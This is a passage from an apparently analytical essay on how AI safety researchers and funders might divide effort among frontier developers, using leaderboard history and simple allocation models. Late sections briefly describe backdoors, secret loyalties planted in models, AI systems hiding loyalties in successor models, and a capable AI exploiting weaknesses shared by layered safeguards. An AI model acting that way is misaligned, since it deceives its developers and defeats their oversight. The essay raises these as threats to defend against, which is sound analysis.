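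Many of the margins were also tiny. Claude 3 Opus beat GPT-4 by 0.3 points, although each score is uncertain by several points. Claude Fable 5 is 0.8 points ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro in the later edition and 0.3 points behind it in the earlier one. Epoch counts any increase as a change of leader, and acknowledges that several leads would be moderately longer if it counted only statistically significant differences.

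A yearly rate of change is hard to estimate from this record because it depends on the date chosen. OpenAI led on 31 January in 2024, 2025 and 2026, which suggests the lead never changes. But on 31 July the leader was OpenAI in 2023, Anthropic in 2024, OpenAI in 2025 and Anthropic in 2026, which suggests it changes every year.

The record moved between OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in this period, and no other company held it. A funder who supported safety work at all three would always have supported some at the leader, whereas one who supported a single company would have missed the leader at least part of the time.

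### How far behind the others are

Below the top place, the order can change a great deal in a year. These are the best scores of eight developers in Epoch's later edition, of which Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot are Chinese:

| Developer | End of July 2025 | End of July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 147.5 | 161.7 |
| xAI | 146.9 | 153.9 |
| Google | 145.8 | 154.6 |
| Alibaba | 144.8 | 153.6 |
| Anthropic | 143.0 | 162.5 |
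| DeepSeek | 142.0 | 154.4 |
| Moonshot | 140.6 | 157.3 |
| Meta | 133.0 | 154.3 |

Anthropic rose from fifth to first among these eight, while xAI fell from second to seventh. The middle scores are close enough that some ranks could be wrong, but anyone choosing a likely leader from model scores in summer 2025 would have had little reason to choose Anthropic.

Dividing a gap in points by the yearly rise in the record score gives a rough lead time. The record has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first models trained to reason at length before answering. At that pace, Anthropic's lead in July 2026 was less than three weeks over OpenAI and nearly seven months over Google. Before mid-November, Google had the top model on the Artificial Analysis index. The two indexes measure different things, but this suggests that a rival can close a seven-month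 gap in well under seven months, perhaps because it already had a better model in preparation.

The same conversion helps estimate how far behind two groups are that a careful American leader cannot easily influence. Developers of *open-weight* models publish the trained model itself, so anyone with enough computing power can run or alter it. Epoch AI found that the best of these had trailed the best closed models by an average of four months, or 8 points, since January 2026. At 14 points a year, 8 points would be almost seven months, so the lag is perhaps four to seven months. Epoch AI also found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months.

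Moonshot's Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, came out in July 2026 with 157.3 points, a level OpenAI had passed in March. If the leading American companies all agreed to stop at some dangerous level of capability, they might have only a few months before an open-weight model, which nobody could withdraw, reached the same level. Their pause might also slow the followers, who learn from the leaders' published work and products. Still, a lead of several months is about what Karnofsky's argument requires, and no single company has had one that long over its nearest American rival since 2024.

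### The view from 2017

Three years of scores is a short record for a decision that may have to last ten years. In March 2017 Open Philanthropy looked for companies that were explicitly working towards transformative AI, were advancing the state of the art and employed top researchers. It named OpenAI and DeepMind, and thought Vicarious, which published much less about its work, might also qualify. The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, a think tank, searched more widely and counted 45 projects aiming at AGI in 2017 and 72 in 2020.

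The funder's short list has held up fairly well. OpenAI and DeepMind are still in the leading group, though Vicarious is not. The obvious omission is Anthropic, which was founded in 2021. Its future chief executive, Dario Amodei, was an OpenAI researcher in 2017 and one of the funder's technical advisers. Even someone who had correctly identified the people who would matter would not have found them all at the same company nine years later.

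Other newcomers have caught up quickly. xAI and DeepSeek were both founded in 2023. In January 2025 DeepSeek's R1 scored 139.7 points, three below the record. That July, xAI's Grok 4 came within 0.6 points of first place, though the company then fell back. Anthropic took the record about three years after its founding. A ten-year plan made in 2026 should therefore allow for the leader being a company that does not exist yet.

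Open Philanthropy considered it very hard to predict or plan for anything ten or more years away. It saw this as a reason to work closely with OpenAI, because the relationship would help it understand and respond to many possible situations. Uncertainty can be a reason for close ties with one developer if those ties also bring knowledge that is useful elsewhere. But by the same reasoning, working with two developers would bring more of this knowledge than working with one, unless divided attention made both relationships shallow.

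Economists have long argued about how durable market leadership is. John Sutton's 2007 paper *Market Share Dynamics and the "Persistence of Leadership" Debate* contrasts a view associated with the historian Alfred Chandler, that leaders usually stay in front for a long time, with Joseph Schumpeter's view that leadership is temporary. Neither view gives a replacement rate for AI leaders, but each suggests a range. A leader with a 10 per cent chance of being replaced each year stays in front for ten years on average. If the chance is 30 per cent, the average is a little over three years.

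### A ten-year calculation

Those rates can be put into a simple model. Suppose there are five contenders, because Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) lists five developers as having the most computing power in 2025 and 2026: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Each year the leader has a probability q of losing first place, and if it does, each of the four rivals is equally likely to replace it.

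Let p be the chance that the original leader is on top this year. Next year it can be on top because it led and kept its place, or because it was behind and won its place back. Its chance is then

(1 − q)p + (q ÷ 4)(1 − p)

Starting from p = 1 and repeating this for t years gives

1/5 + (4/5)(1 − 5q/4)^t

With t = 10, this becomes 1/5 + (4/5)(1 − 5q/4)^10. The table gives the results for three horizons:

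| Yearly chance of replacement (q) | After 3 years | After 5 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 74% | 61% | 41% |
| 20% | 54% | 39% | 25% |
| 30% | 40% | 28% | 21% |

All the figures approach 20 per cent, the chance of picking the leader at random from five companies. At q = 20 per cent, today's leader has a 25 per cent chance of leading after ten years, and each rival has about 19 per cent. Today's leader is still the best single guess, but a modest difference in how careful the companies are, or in how willing they are to listen to safety staff, would outweigh this small advantage.

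The assumption that all rivals are equally likely to take over is wrong for short periods. After losing the record, OpenAI won it back four times out of four, although its chance under the model was one in four each time. A strong former leader therefore has better prospects than the formula implies. Newcomers lower the chance that today's leader is ahead after ten years. With ten contenders instead of five, it falls from 25 to 17 per cent at the same q.

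The formula also ignores the size of a lead. It counts a company three weeks ahead on the chosen day as the leader, just as it would a company two years ahead, although only the second could pause for long without losing its lead. And it keeps q fixed for the whole decade, which is the assumption that people who expect a lasting lead are most likely to reject.

### Why the next lead might last longer

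The cost of computing power is one reason to expect q to fall. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* predicted in 2025 that the world's stock of AI chips would grow tenfold between March of that year and December 2027, to the equivalent of 100 million H100s. It also predicted that the leading developers would use a growing share, with the largest two or three reaching 15 to 20 per cent. The predicted growth rate implies about 18 million H100s at the end of 2025. Epoch later estimated that companies had sold 20 million by then and were operating 16 million, which is close to the forecast.

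Ownership is concentrated too. Epoch AI reports that Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Oracle control about two-thirds of the world's AI computing power, up from about 60 per cent at the start of 2024. A start-up founded in 2027 would have to rent computing power from these companies or buy an enormous number of chips. Revenue also helps the leading developers stay ahead, because sales pay for more computing power, which produces better models and therefore more sales.

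These pressures make it harder to join the leading group, but they may not keep any one member on top. Two or three companies with similar resources can go on overtaking one another. Computing power has not been decisive so far. Meta was one of the largest owners of AI chips in July 2025, yet its best model was about 14 points behind OpenAI's, or roughly a year at the usual pace. Epoch AI notes that Meta does not devote all its chips to its frontier laboratory. Anthropic, which owns very little hardware, had the best score a year later.

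If AI speeds up AI research enough, whoever is ahead could gain an advantage that nobody else could overcome. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) explain how this speed-up would work in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*. AI systems help write the software, run the experiments and design the chips for the next generation of AI, which is then better at all of these tasks, so each round takes less time than the one before. The researchers think the heavy use of AI coding agents may already be an early stage of this.

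A small lead could matter a great deal under those conditions. At 14 points a year, a rival three months behind the leader is 3.5 points behind on Epoch's index. William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, quoted by Rendall and colleagues, think a general acceleration of about tenfold is likely if nobody agrees to slow down. If automated research made AI progress ten times as fast, the same three months would put the rival 35 points behind, nearly the whole distance from GPT-4 to Claude Fable 5. The rival's model might then be useless for competing with the leader's or defending against it.

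Developers show early signs of taking this possibility seriously. GPT-6.2 Astra is the first public model that OpenAI rates as "high" for AI self-improvement, its category for the ability to speed up the development of new AI. InfoCity reports that the company extended its monitoring as a result. But OpenAI sells access to the model, so rivals can use it within the terms of service. They can also use their own models of similar quality. A developer would gain a large and lasting advantage from automated research only if its best research system were much better than anything its competitors could buy or build.

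Rendall and colleagues cite analysts who think espionage would make even that advantage short-lived. They also cite others who doubt that AI progress can accelerate so sharply, because good ideas still have to go through procurement and production. They write mainly about rivalry between the United States and China, but theft would be at least as serious a problem for a leading company, which has fewer ways to protect its secrets than a state does.

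Even if automated research makes a lead permanent, we still don't know which company will have it. Companies may keep overtaking one another until the acceleration begins, and then stop. In that case the past record is a poor guide to how long the final lead will last, but still a fair guide to how uncertain we should be beforehand about who will hold it. If the lead becomes permanent three years from now and q is 20 per cent until then, today's leader has a 54 per cent chance of being the company that keeps it. This is much better than its 25 per cent chance after ten years of ordinary competition, and it makes the case for backing today's leader considerably stronger.

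### How much time is left

The horizon chosen in the table therefore matters as much as the value of q. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which 2,778 AI experts gave a 50 per cent chance that AI would outperform people at nearly all tasks by 2047. They add that estimates have since fallen quickly, that many people now expect AGI within a decade, and that a few believe it has already arrived. At q = 20 per cent, today's leader would have a 54 per cent chance of leading in 2029 but only about 20 per cent in 2047, no better than a random pick from the five.

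People who expect the decisive systems by 2029 have good reason to discount the record from 2017 to 2026, because a new company may not have time to form, raise money and catch up the way Anthropic and xAI did. If they are right about the date, probably no new company will join the leading group. That narrows the choice to perhaps three to five developers, but it doesn't settle which one to back, since the leading company has changed several times within periods shorter than three years.

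There are fewer forecasts of who will win than of when. AI 2027 forecast that computing power would concentrate among the leading companies and gave OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google and Meta as examples, a list that includes almost every plausible American candidate. Xu, in *AI safety researchers might be allocated too heavily to Anthropic*, thought it plausible that Google DeepMind would build the smartest models.

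Most people are unsure about timelines, but they can average the results for different horizons, weighting each by how likely they think it is. If someone gives equal weight to decisive systems arriving in three years and in twenty, with q at 20 per cent, today's leader has about a 37 per cent chance of leading when they arrive. That is Anthropic's chance if it is certain to be today's leader. If the person is only 60 per cent sure that it is, and the other four developers share the remaining 40 per cent, Anthropic's chance falls below 29 per cent. Using this figure instead of 0.5 in the earlier illustration of the three bets, with the chances for care and influence unchanged, lowers the product from 0.15 to less than 0.09.

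## When concentrating is better than spreading

In the earlier example, all hundred researchers went to the favourite, even though it had less than a 30 per cent chance of leading, because each added as much as the one before. An investor that unsure which company would do best would buy shares in several, because losing all their savings would hurt them more than doubling the savings would help. Someone who wants to do as much good as possible on average doesn't have this reason to spread their efforts.

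In *Giving your all* (1997), the economist Steven Landsburg made this argument about charity. He imagined someone who plans to give to the aid agency CARE today and to the American Cancer Society tomorrow. Hearing that a stranger is also giving to CARE shouldn't change this person's plan to give there first. But if a stranger's gift doesn't make the Cancer Society the better choice, the donor's own gift doesn't either, so tomorrow's money should go to CARE too. Tim Harford, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Should we diversify our charitable giving?* (2006), thinks people find this unconvincing partly because they are used to diversifying their investments.

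*The one charity theorem* gives a short proof that a small budget does the most good when it all goes to one charity. To estimate the good a small budget does, multiply the money each charity gets by the good an extra dollar does there, then add up the results. The total is largest when all the money goes to the charity where an extra dollar does the most good. This holds even when the donor is uncertain how much good that is, because the donor can use a best guess for each charity.

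The proof fails if a project needs some minimum amount to work, or if the budget is large compared with the recipient. A hundred safety researchers are a large budget in this sense, because developers' safety teams are small. Snowden (2019), in *Should we give to more than one charity?*, likewise concludes that the best reasons for splitting apply to large grant-makers and rarely to ordinary donors.

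Learning can justify spreading even when returns don't diminish. EA Forum's *Philanthropic diversification* includes among its reasons for splitting donations that new evidence may change a donor's mind and that giving to several charities makes it easier to learn about each. Suppose a researcher does 1 unit of good a year at a familiar developer, and either 0 or 1.8 at an untested one, with equal chances, depending on whether the managers listen. The untested developer averages 0.9, so a hundred researchers who can't move for two years should all join the familiar one, where they achieve 200 units in total.

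If the researchers can move between developers, ten of them should try the untested developer first. That reduces the value of the first year's work by 1 unit on average. In the second year, everyone can go wherever the work has proved more useful, which is worth 140 units on average instead of 100. Most of this gain disappears if few researchers are willing to change employers once the result is known.

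### Hedging against being wrong

Some philosophers reject the aim of doing the most good on average. Buchak (2023), in *How Should Risk and Ambiguity Affect Our Charitable Giving?*, argues that a rational person may care more about what happens if things go badly. Her rule starts with the value of the worst possible outcome, which is guaranteed as a minimum, and adds the value of each possible improvement multiplied by a weight. For a cautious person, this weight is lower than the improvement's probability. In her example the weight is the square of the probability, so a 0.8 chance gets 0.64 and a 0.4 chance gets 0.16.

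This changes the result of the earlier example, in which the favourite has a 60 per cent chance of leading. Sending all hundred researchers to the favourite yields 60 units on average, but under the cautious rule it counts as 0.36 × 100, or 36. An even split yields 50 whoever leads, so it is better under that rule. With these weights, everyone should go to the favourite only if its chance of leading is above about 71 per cent.

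Snowden objects that people may be cautious about their own welfare but should maximise expected welfare when a choice affects others. Even someone who sides with Buchak may have less reason to spread than the example suggests, because Buchak points out that the world is already a gamble and that the best hedge is sometimes to put everything into insurance against its worst outcome.

In AI safety, the worst outcome might be that a careless developer leads. Suppose the future is worth 80 if a careful developer leads and 20 if a careless one does, with equal chances, and that a hundred researchers can add 30 at whichever developer they join, provided it leads. All three policies in the table average 65, but the cautious rule ranks them differently:

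| Where the researchers go | Careful developer leads | Careless developer leads | Value to a cautious person |
|---|---|---|---|
| All to the careful developer | 110 | 20 | 42.5 |
| Half to each | 95 | 35 | 50 |
| All to the careless developer | 80 | 50 | 57.5 |

Caution about how the world turns out can favour concentrating on the developer that people trust least. Caution favours an even split only for someone who wants to be sure that they personally made a difference. That wish is understandable, but it seems a poor reason to accept a worse outcome for everyone else.

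Another reply is that nobody can put an exact probability on who will lead. Someone might say only that one developer's chance is between 40 and 70 per cent, which leaves its single rival between 30 and 60. Sending all hundred researchers to the first developer then averages between 40 and 70 units, while an even split gives exactly 50. A person who dislikes this uncertainty might give three-quarters of the weight to the low figure and a quarter to the high one, for a value of 47.5, and so prefer to split. Equal weights would give 55 and favour sending everyone to the first developer.

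Splitting effort between the two developers helps here because one of them must lead, so a lower chance for one means a higher chance for the other. Buchak shows that splitting doesn't help when the probabilities are unconnected. For instance, both developers could prove careless, and splitting effort between them doesn't reduce uncertainty about that. Her argument therefore gives much stronger support for hedging over who will lead than for hedging over who will be careful.

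Funders may also divide their money between worldviews. A funder who is unsure whether only the leader matters or the outcome depends entirely on the least careful developer could spend half the budget according to each view. If the funder can compare the expected good from each on a common scale, Landsburg's argument applies again, and the whole budget should go to the view with the higher expected return unless returns diminish. The case for splitting is stronger if no such scale exists.

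### A hundred researchers and three developers

Diminishing returns give even a person who cares only about the average a reason to spread. How strong a reason depends on how quickly returns diminish, which a simple model can show. Call the developers A, B and C, and let their chances of being the one that matters be p₁, p₂ and p₃. If x researchers work at the developer that matters, they do f(x) units of good, and researchers elsewhere do none. The aim is to divide 100 researchers so as to maximise

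p₁f(x₁) + p₂f(x₂) + p₃f(x₃)

With constant returns, f(x) = x, so a researcher at A always adds p₁ and everyone should again go to the likeliest leader.

With logarithmic returns, f(x) = ln x, and the next researcher in a team of x adds about 1/x. If researchers at A were adding more than those at B, moving someone from B to A would help, so at the best split the next researcher must add the same everywhere:

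p₁/x₁ = p₂/x₂ = p₃/x₃

With a logarithmic curve, each developer's share of safety staff should be proportional to its chance of leading. If the chances are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the teams have 50, 30 and 20 people. Matching effort to probability is exactly right only for this curve. The curve also makes it infinitely bad for a developer to have no safety staff, so the best split never leaves one out.

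Concentrating can be better than spreading when teams need a critical mass. If a team below some minimum size achieves nothing and a team at or above it achieves 1, the best policy is to staff as many teams as possible, starting with the likeliest leader. With a minimum of 30, all three developers can have a team, and the total is 1. With a minimum of 40, there are only enough people for A and B, and the total is 0.8. An even split among all three would then achieve nothing. With a minimum of 60, everyone should go to A, and the total is 0.5.

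The reader of *AI safety researchers might be allocated too heavily to Anthropic* who wanted to make Anthropic the one good developer reasoned similarly. This reader judged that Anthropic's safety culture was below the threshold for being good enough, but close enough to reach it. On that view, extra people do the most good at a developer just short of the threshold, and the developer's chance of leading matters less.

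Where there is no critical mass, a more realistic curve than the logarithm starts at zero and has a ceiling:

f(x) = 1 − exp(−x/k)

The number k measures how much useful work there is for a team to do. If k is 20, the first 20 researchers achieve 63 per cent of everything a safety team could achieve, 40 achieve 86 per cent and 60 achieve 95 per cent. Making the next researcher equally useful at every developer now gives

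xᵢ = c + k ln pᵢ

where c is whatever number makes the three teams add up to 100. For k = 20 it is about 56.7, and the best split is about 43, 33 and 25 (the rounded figures add up to 101). This is worth 0.82, compared with 0.50 for sending everyone to A. When the formula gives a developer a negative number, that developer gets nobody and the others share the researchers.

| k | Best split between A, B and C | Value of the best split | Value of sending everyone to A |
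|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 38, 33, 29 | 0.97 | 0.50 |
| 20 | 43, 33, 25 | 0.82 | 0.50 |
| 50 | 57, 32, 11 | 0.52 | 0.43 |
| 100 | 76, 24, 0 | 0.33 | 0.32 |
| 200 | 100, 0, 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

C drops out once k exceeds about 76. B drops out when even the hundredth researcher at A adds more than the first would at B, which happens when k is greater than

100 ÷ ln(0.5/0.3) ≈ 196

The choice matters most when k is small. Concentrating gives up about two-fifths of the available benefit at k = 20, but about 4 per cent at k = 100. The exact proportions matter much less than having some people at each developer. At k = 20, an even split is worth 0.81 and the proportional split of 50, 30 and 20 is worth 0.82, which is almost the same as the best split.

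The chances used here also favour A more than the record of the last few years does. If the leader has a 20 per cent chance of being replaced each year, today's leader has about a 25 per cent chance of leading in ten years, and each of its four rivals has about a 19 per cent chance. With those chances, k would have to exceed about 380 before all hundred researchers should join today's leader.

Researchers may have less influence at some developers than at others. If those at B and C achieve only half as much as those at A, the weights become 0.5, 0.15 and 0.1. At k = 20, the best split is then 52, 28 and 20, a shift of only nine people. The shift is much larger at higher values of k, and everyone should join A once k passes about 83.

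Much therefore depends on k, which is a guess. In 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, an interview from July 2025, Karnofsky listed 39 projects he was excited to see happen, from training deceptive models for study to preventing hidden loyalties. The list included only projects he had happened to come across. This suggests that a company could employ many more safety researchers before running out of useful work, which would make k fairly large. However, he had joined Anthropic that year, and a long list of worthwhile projects doesn't show that the later ones are worth nearly as much as the first.

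### When the work reaches other developers

The model has so far assumed that safety work at one developer does nothing for the others. If a share t of its benefit transfers, developer A gains as though it had

x₁ + t(x₂ + x₃)

researchers, and the same goes for B and C. With t = 0.5 and everyone at A, the other two each gain as much as they would from 50 researchers of their own. At k = 20 that is already most of what a safety team could achieve. The table compares sending everyone to A with the split of 43, 33 and 25:

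| Transfer (t) | Everyone at A | Split of 43, 33 and 25 | Gain from spreading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.497 | 0.824 | 0.327 |
| 0.1 | 0.693 | 0.874 | 0.180 |
| 0.25 | 0.853 | 0.923 | 0.070 |
| 0.5 | 0.956 | 0.966 | 0.011 |

Even a transfer of 0.1 removes almost half the gain from spreading, and a transfer of 0.5 removes nearly all of it. Spreading is still slightly better at 0.5, but a modest drawback, such as a few researchers working less well in smaller teams, would outweigh the difference.

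Transfer has the same effect on the best split as slower diminishing returns. The formula for the split stays the same, except that k ÷ (1 − t) replaces k. Everyone should therefore join A when

k > 196 × (1 − t)

At k = 20 this requires a transfer of about 0.9. At k = 100, where the best split without transfer is 76 and 24, a transfer of 0.5 is enough. So if there is plenty of useful work to do and half of its benefit reaches competitors, all hundred researchers should go to the most likely leader.

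The number t averages over very different kinds of work. A published method for detecting deception might help every developer, whereas persuading one company's managers to delay a release helps mainly at that company. A funder could sensibly concentrate the researchers who publish methods and spread out the people who review releases. The actual amount of transfer matters more to this argument than small differences in developers' chances of leading.

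### When the leader is not the only one that matters

These results all assume that a single developer decides the outcome. Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* uses city walls to explain three other possibilities, which Jack Hirshleifer distinguished in 1983. If a wall's strength depends on the combined work of all its builders, defending the city is an *additive* problem. If attackers can climb over the lowest point, it is a *weakest-link* problem. If the city has several walls and only the highest matters, it is a *best-shot* problem.

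The same hundred researchers, with k = 20 and no transfer except in the additive case, have very different values under these assumptions:

| Split | Only the leader matters | Weakest link | Best shot | Additive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100, 0, 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| 43, 33, 25 | 0.82 | 0.71 | 0.88 | 0.99 |
| 33, 33, 33 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.99 |

In a weakest-link problem, the developers' chances of leading don't matter, because a disaster at the developer least likely to lead is as bad as one at the favourite. Every developer should have a safety team, and it is best to split researchers evenly among them. In a best-shot problem, all the researchers should work together, and it hardly matters which developer employs them as long as its success protects everyone. In an additive problem, only the total amount of safety work matters, as with complete transfer, so researchers should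 work wherever they are most productive.

A funder who can't decide between the first two columns loses little by splitting evenly, since that is best if safety depends on the weakest link and almost best if it depends only on the leader. Splitting evenly loses more if safety is a best-shot problem, which it would be if a single discovery could make all advanced AI safe or if one trustworthy system could protect the world from the others. Windows on Theory's *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025) argues that one brilliant idea is unlikely to be enough and that safety will probably need several layers of defence, with a lot of work both before and after a system's release.

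Varian also considers participants who each look after their own interests. In a weakest-link problem, none of them gains by being more careful than the least careful one, so whoever gets the least benefit from safety for its cost sets the level for all. Adding participants tends to lower that level, because it raises the chance that one of them finds safety very expensive. An AI company that doubts the danger sees little benefit in precautions, so it could set the level, and making a careful company more careful would then achieve nothing.

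In best-shot and additive problems, people are tempted to let others contribute. Harrison and Hirshleifer, in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest-Link/Best-Shot Models of Public Goods*, expected this free riding to be greatest in best-shot problems and least in weakest-link ones, and their experiments strongly confirmed it. If AI safety is a best-shot problem, most developers will probably leave it to whichever company cares most. Outside support for that company's safety work would then benefit its rivals too, which is a reasonable argument for backing one careful leader.

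Real problems often lie between these extremes. Cornes (2007), in *Weak Links, Good Shots*, studies "weaker-link" problems, where a low contribution does more damage than a high one can make up for but does not alone decide the outcome. AI safety is probably like this if every developer can cause a disaster. In the earlier example, one developer has a 90 per cent chance of avoiding disaster and the other has a 70 per cent chance. Adding ten points to the careful developer's chance raises the chance that both avoid disaster from 63 to 70 per cent, and adding ten points to the other's raises it to 72. The difference is small, so helping the careful developer would be better if its managers were slightly easier to influence.

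### O-rings and Swiss cheese

The same distinction matters inside a company. Another reader replying to Xu in *AI safety researchers might be allocated too heavily to Anthropic* thought the right allocation depends on whether safety at a developer is more of an O-ring process or a Swiss-cheese process. In an *O-ring process*, every task has to succeed. The encyclopedia article *O-Ring Theory* traces the name to the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded because one component, the O-rings, failed. In a *Swiss-cheese process*, each safeguard has holes, like a slice of cheese, but a disaster happens only if a problem gets through all of them.

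*The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development* (Kremer, 1993) showed that when a mistake in any task can spoil the product, the most skilled workers end up working together. A small example shows why, and how Swiss-cheese safety differs. Two developers each need two safety researchers. Of the four available, two are strong and succeed 90 per cent of the time, while the other two succeed 50 per cent of the time, all independently. The strong researchers can work at the same developer or at different ones.

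| Process and placement | Average number of safe developers | Chance that at least one is safe | Chance that both are safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| O-ring, strong researchers together | 1.06 | 86% | 20% |
| O-ring, strong researchers apart | 0.90 | 70% | 20% |
| Swiss cheese, strong researchers together | 1.74 | 99.75% | 74% |
| Swiss cheese, strong researchers apart | 1.90 | 99.75% | 90% |

Strong researchers should work together under O-ring safety, because a weak colleague wastes much of what a strong one achieves. They should separate under Swiss-cheese safety, because a second strong researcher mostly catches mistakes the first has already caught.

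Whether people concentrate at one developer or spread across two makes no difference in two cases. If safety is an O-ring process and the world needs both developers to be safe, all four people must succeed wherever they work. If safety is a Swiss-cheese process and one safe developer is enough, all four must fail before anything goes badly wrong. So Xu's readers could agree about how safety works within a company and still disagree about where to work, because they differ on whether the world needs one safe developer or all of them. The reader who wanted to make Anthropic good admitted it was hard to explain why having at least one good developer would help.

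The figures for Swiss-cheese safety are probably too optimistic because they assume that safeguards fail independently. A capable AI that wanted to cause harm could look for a weakness that several safeguards share, and researchers at one company who use the same methods may overlook the same problem. When safety works in layers, this is another reason to spread researchers across companies, since different teams are more likely to try different approaches.

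### Theft and sabotage

In the 80,000 Hours interview, Karnofsky imagined ten companies with similarly capable models, one or three of which have excellent protection against the theft of *model weights*, the numbers that make up a trained model. He argued that this brings hardly any safety benefit, because a state that can't steal from those companies will steal from another. Nearly all of the benefit, in his view, comes when the tenth company is secure.

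Protection against sabotage works differently. An attacker might insert a *backdoor*, a hidden instruction that makes a model misbehave when triggered, or give the model a secret loyalty to someone other than its owner. If seven of the ten companies have been sabotaged, people can still rely on models from the other three, which is far better than having none. Karnofsky thought the benefit grows roughly in proportion to the number of companies protected. It might grow faster if a company can prove that its models are sound, since customers would switch to it from the others.

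If protecting each of the ten companies takes 30 security staff, a hundred people can protect only three. They would do almost nothing to prevent theft, however they were divided, unless someone else protected the other seven, because thieves could target an unprotected company. But they could protect three-tenths of the models from sabotage. A funder with limited money who believes Karnofsky's figures should therefore pay for protection against sabotage and leave theft to governments, which can require all ten companies to improve their security. The choice is less sharp in practice because many measures help with both.

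The example about theft depends on the ten models being equally good. If one company is six months ahead, a thief who steals from a rival gets a model that is six months behind. Protecting the leader's weights then preserves its lead, and Karnofsky's own case for backing a careful leader relies on such leads. Theft is a weakest-link problem when the companies are level, as they nearly were in late 2026, but the leader's security matters more than its rivals' as one company pulls ahead.

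He was also thinking of sabotage by AI. Once AI systems do most of the work of building their successors, they could themselves hide loyalties in the new models. If that happened at every company that used similar methods, protecting one company well could be extremely valuable, because its models might be the only trustworthy ones left to check the others.

### What the next researcher should do

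A split of 43, 33 and 25 describes where a whole community should end up, but where any one person should go depends on where everyone else already is. If the three teams start empty and people join one at a time, each choosing the team where they add most, the first ten should all join A. After that some should join B, and nobody should join C until about 26 people have joined the other two. A funder who can support only eight researchers should therefore send them all to A, even though a hundred should spread out. Landsburg's advice to small donors follows from the same model as the case for spreading.

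But if the three teams already have 60, 20 and 5 people, the next researcher does over six times as much good at C as at A, even though C is less likely to lead. Buchak similarly argues that if everyone else is backing the favourite charity, cautious donors should give to the less popular one to hedge on behalf of the whole group.

The same reasoning applies to the 2025 headcounts of 40 at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind and 15 at OpenAI. If k is 20 and researchers have equal influence everywhere, joining Anthropic makes more sense than joining OpenAI only for someone who thinks Anthropic is at least about 3.5 times as likely to be the company that matters. The threshold against Google DeepMind is 1.65 times. If k is 200, the threshold against OpenAI falls to 1.13 times. Anthropic's larger headcount is therefore a strong reason to go elsewhere only if safety teams quickly run out of useful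 work.

Problems arise when many people make the same calculation at once. According to the EA Forum, if all donors give to the charity they think best, they may together give it more than it can use well. In the model, a hundred researchers who all chose A without knowing about one another would achieve 0.50 instead of 0.82. The blog post *Diversity In Giving* (2011) quotes a friend's suggestion that when people's choices are correlated, individuals might need to diversify or choose partly at random.

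Choosing at random does surprisingly little harm. If each of the hundred researchers joined A, B or C with chances of 43, 33 and 25 per cent (again rounded), the teams would usually be a few people too large or too small, but the average result would still be 0.82. Researchers who can see how many people have already joined each company don't need to choose at random. They can join the team that is most short of people or, once the teams are about the right size, go wherever they would do their best work, since the next researcher then adds the same at all three.

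Karnofsky suggested a rule of this kind in the 80,000 Hours interview. He thought that out of every ten talented people who care about safety, perhaps eight or nine should go to the most responsible company they can think of and the rest elsewhere. Each person could ask where they fall in that distribution, or choose at random. With chances of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the model assigns 85 out of 100 people to A only when k is about 137 with no transfer, or about 68 with a transfer of 0.5.

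## How far safety work at one developer helps the others

Safety researchers lose little by concentrating at the developer most likely to lead if most of the benefit of their work also reaches its rivals. Whether it does depends on the kind of work. For work at one developer to make another's models safer, the second developer has to learn about it, be able to use it on its own systems and be willing to accept the expense and any other drawbacks.

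Published training methods and test suites usually meet the first two conditions. So do written policies, which any company can read and adapt. Security work mostly helps only the company that does it, since securing Anthropic's servers doesn't protect Google's. The same is true of checking a company's own training runs for signs of trouble. Delaying a release also affects only one company, and rivals may win customers in the meantime.

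Many safety projects only partly help other developers. Anthropic (2026) says its safety policy led it to build better *classifiers*, filters that block requests for help with chemical and biological weapons, and that some other companies have since built similar ones. The idea spread, but Anthropic's staff also had to fit the filters into its products, keep their running costs down, handle complaints about blocked harmless requests and decide which customers could have exemptions. Every other company has to do that work itself.

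### A method that spread

In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published a technique called *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, in which people compare a model's outputs and training makes the model more likely to produce the kind they prefer. In 2022 OpenAI used it to make language models follow instructions. The same year Anthropic, which didn't exist when the 2017 paper came out, published a variation in which an AI does much of the judging, guided by a written list of principles.

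Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024), in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, point out that training on human feedback began as safety research but also makes AI more helpful to its users. They expected companies to favour safety research that brings quick benefits. Work on stopping models from seeking power has weaker prospects, because customers may want an AI that plans ahead and pursues its goals persistently. A rival could read a paper on that problem with interest and never use the method. Human feedback is therefore a more favourable example than most of safety work spreading between developers. It also probably helped turn language models into popular products, which gave companies more reason to race.

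Researchers also took the method with them when they changed employers. Dario Amodei co-wrote the 2017 paper four years before he helped to found Anthropic. If all safety researchers stayed at one company, less of their knowledge would spread this way.

### Anthropic's policy and the ones that followed

Anthropic's 2023 scaling policy required stricter safeguards for a model that could, for example, help people make biological weapons. OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework three months later, in December 2023, and Google DeepMind published the first version of its Frontier Safety Framework on 17 May 2024. By early 2026 eleven other companies had such frameworks. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, reports that many of them had modelled theirs on Anthropic's.

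Anthropic counts other developers' adoption of safety frameworks as a success for its attempt to start a race to the top. The order of events and the similar structure of the documents fit its account. But METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) traces the idea to METR, which introduced it in 2023 before any company had such a policy. The British government also promoted "responsible capability scaling" that year. In May 2024, the month Google DeepMind published its first framework, sixteen companies at the AI Seoul Summit promised to publish one. California has since made frameworks compulsory for large developers, and the European Union's code of practice contains a similar commitment.

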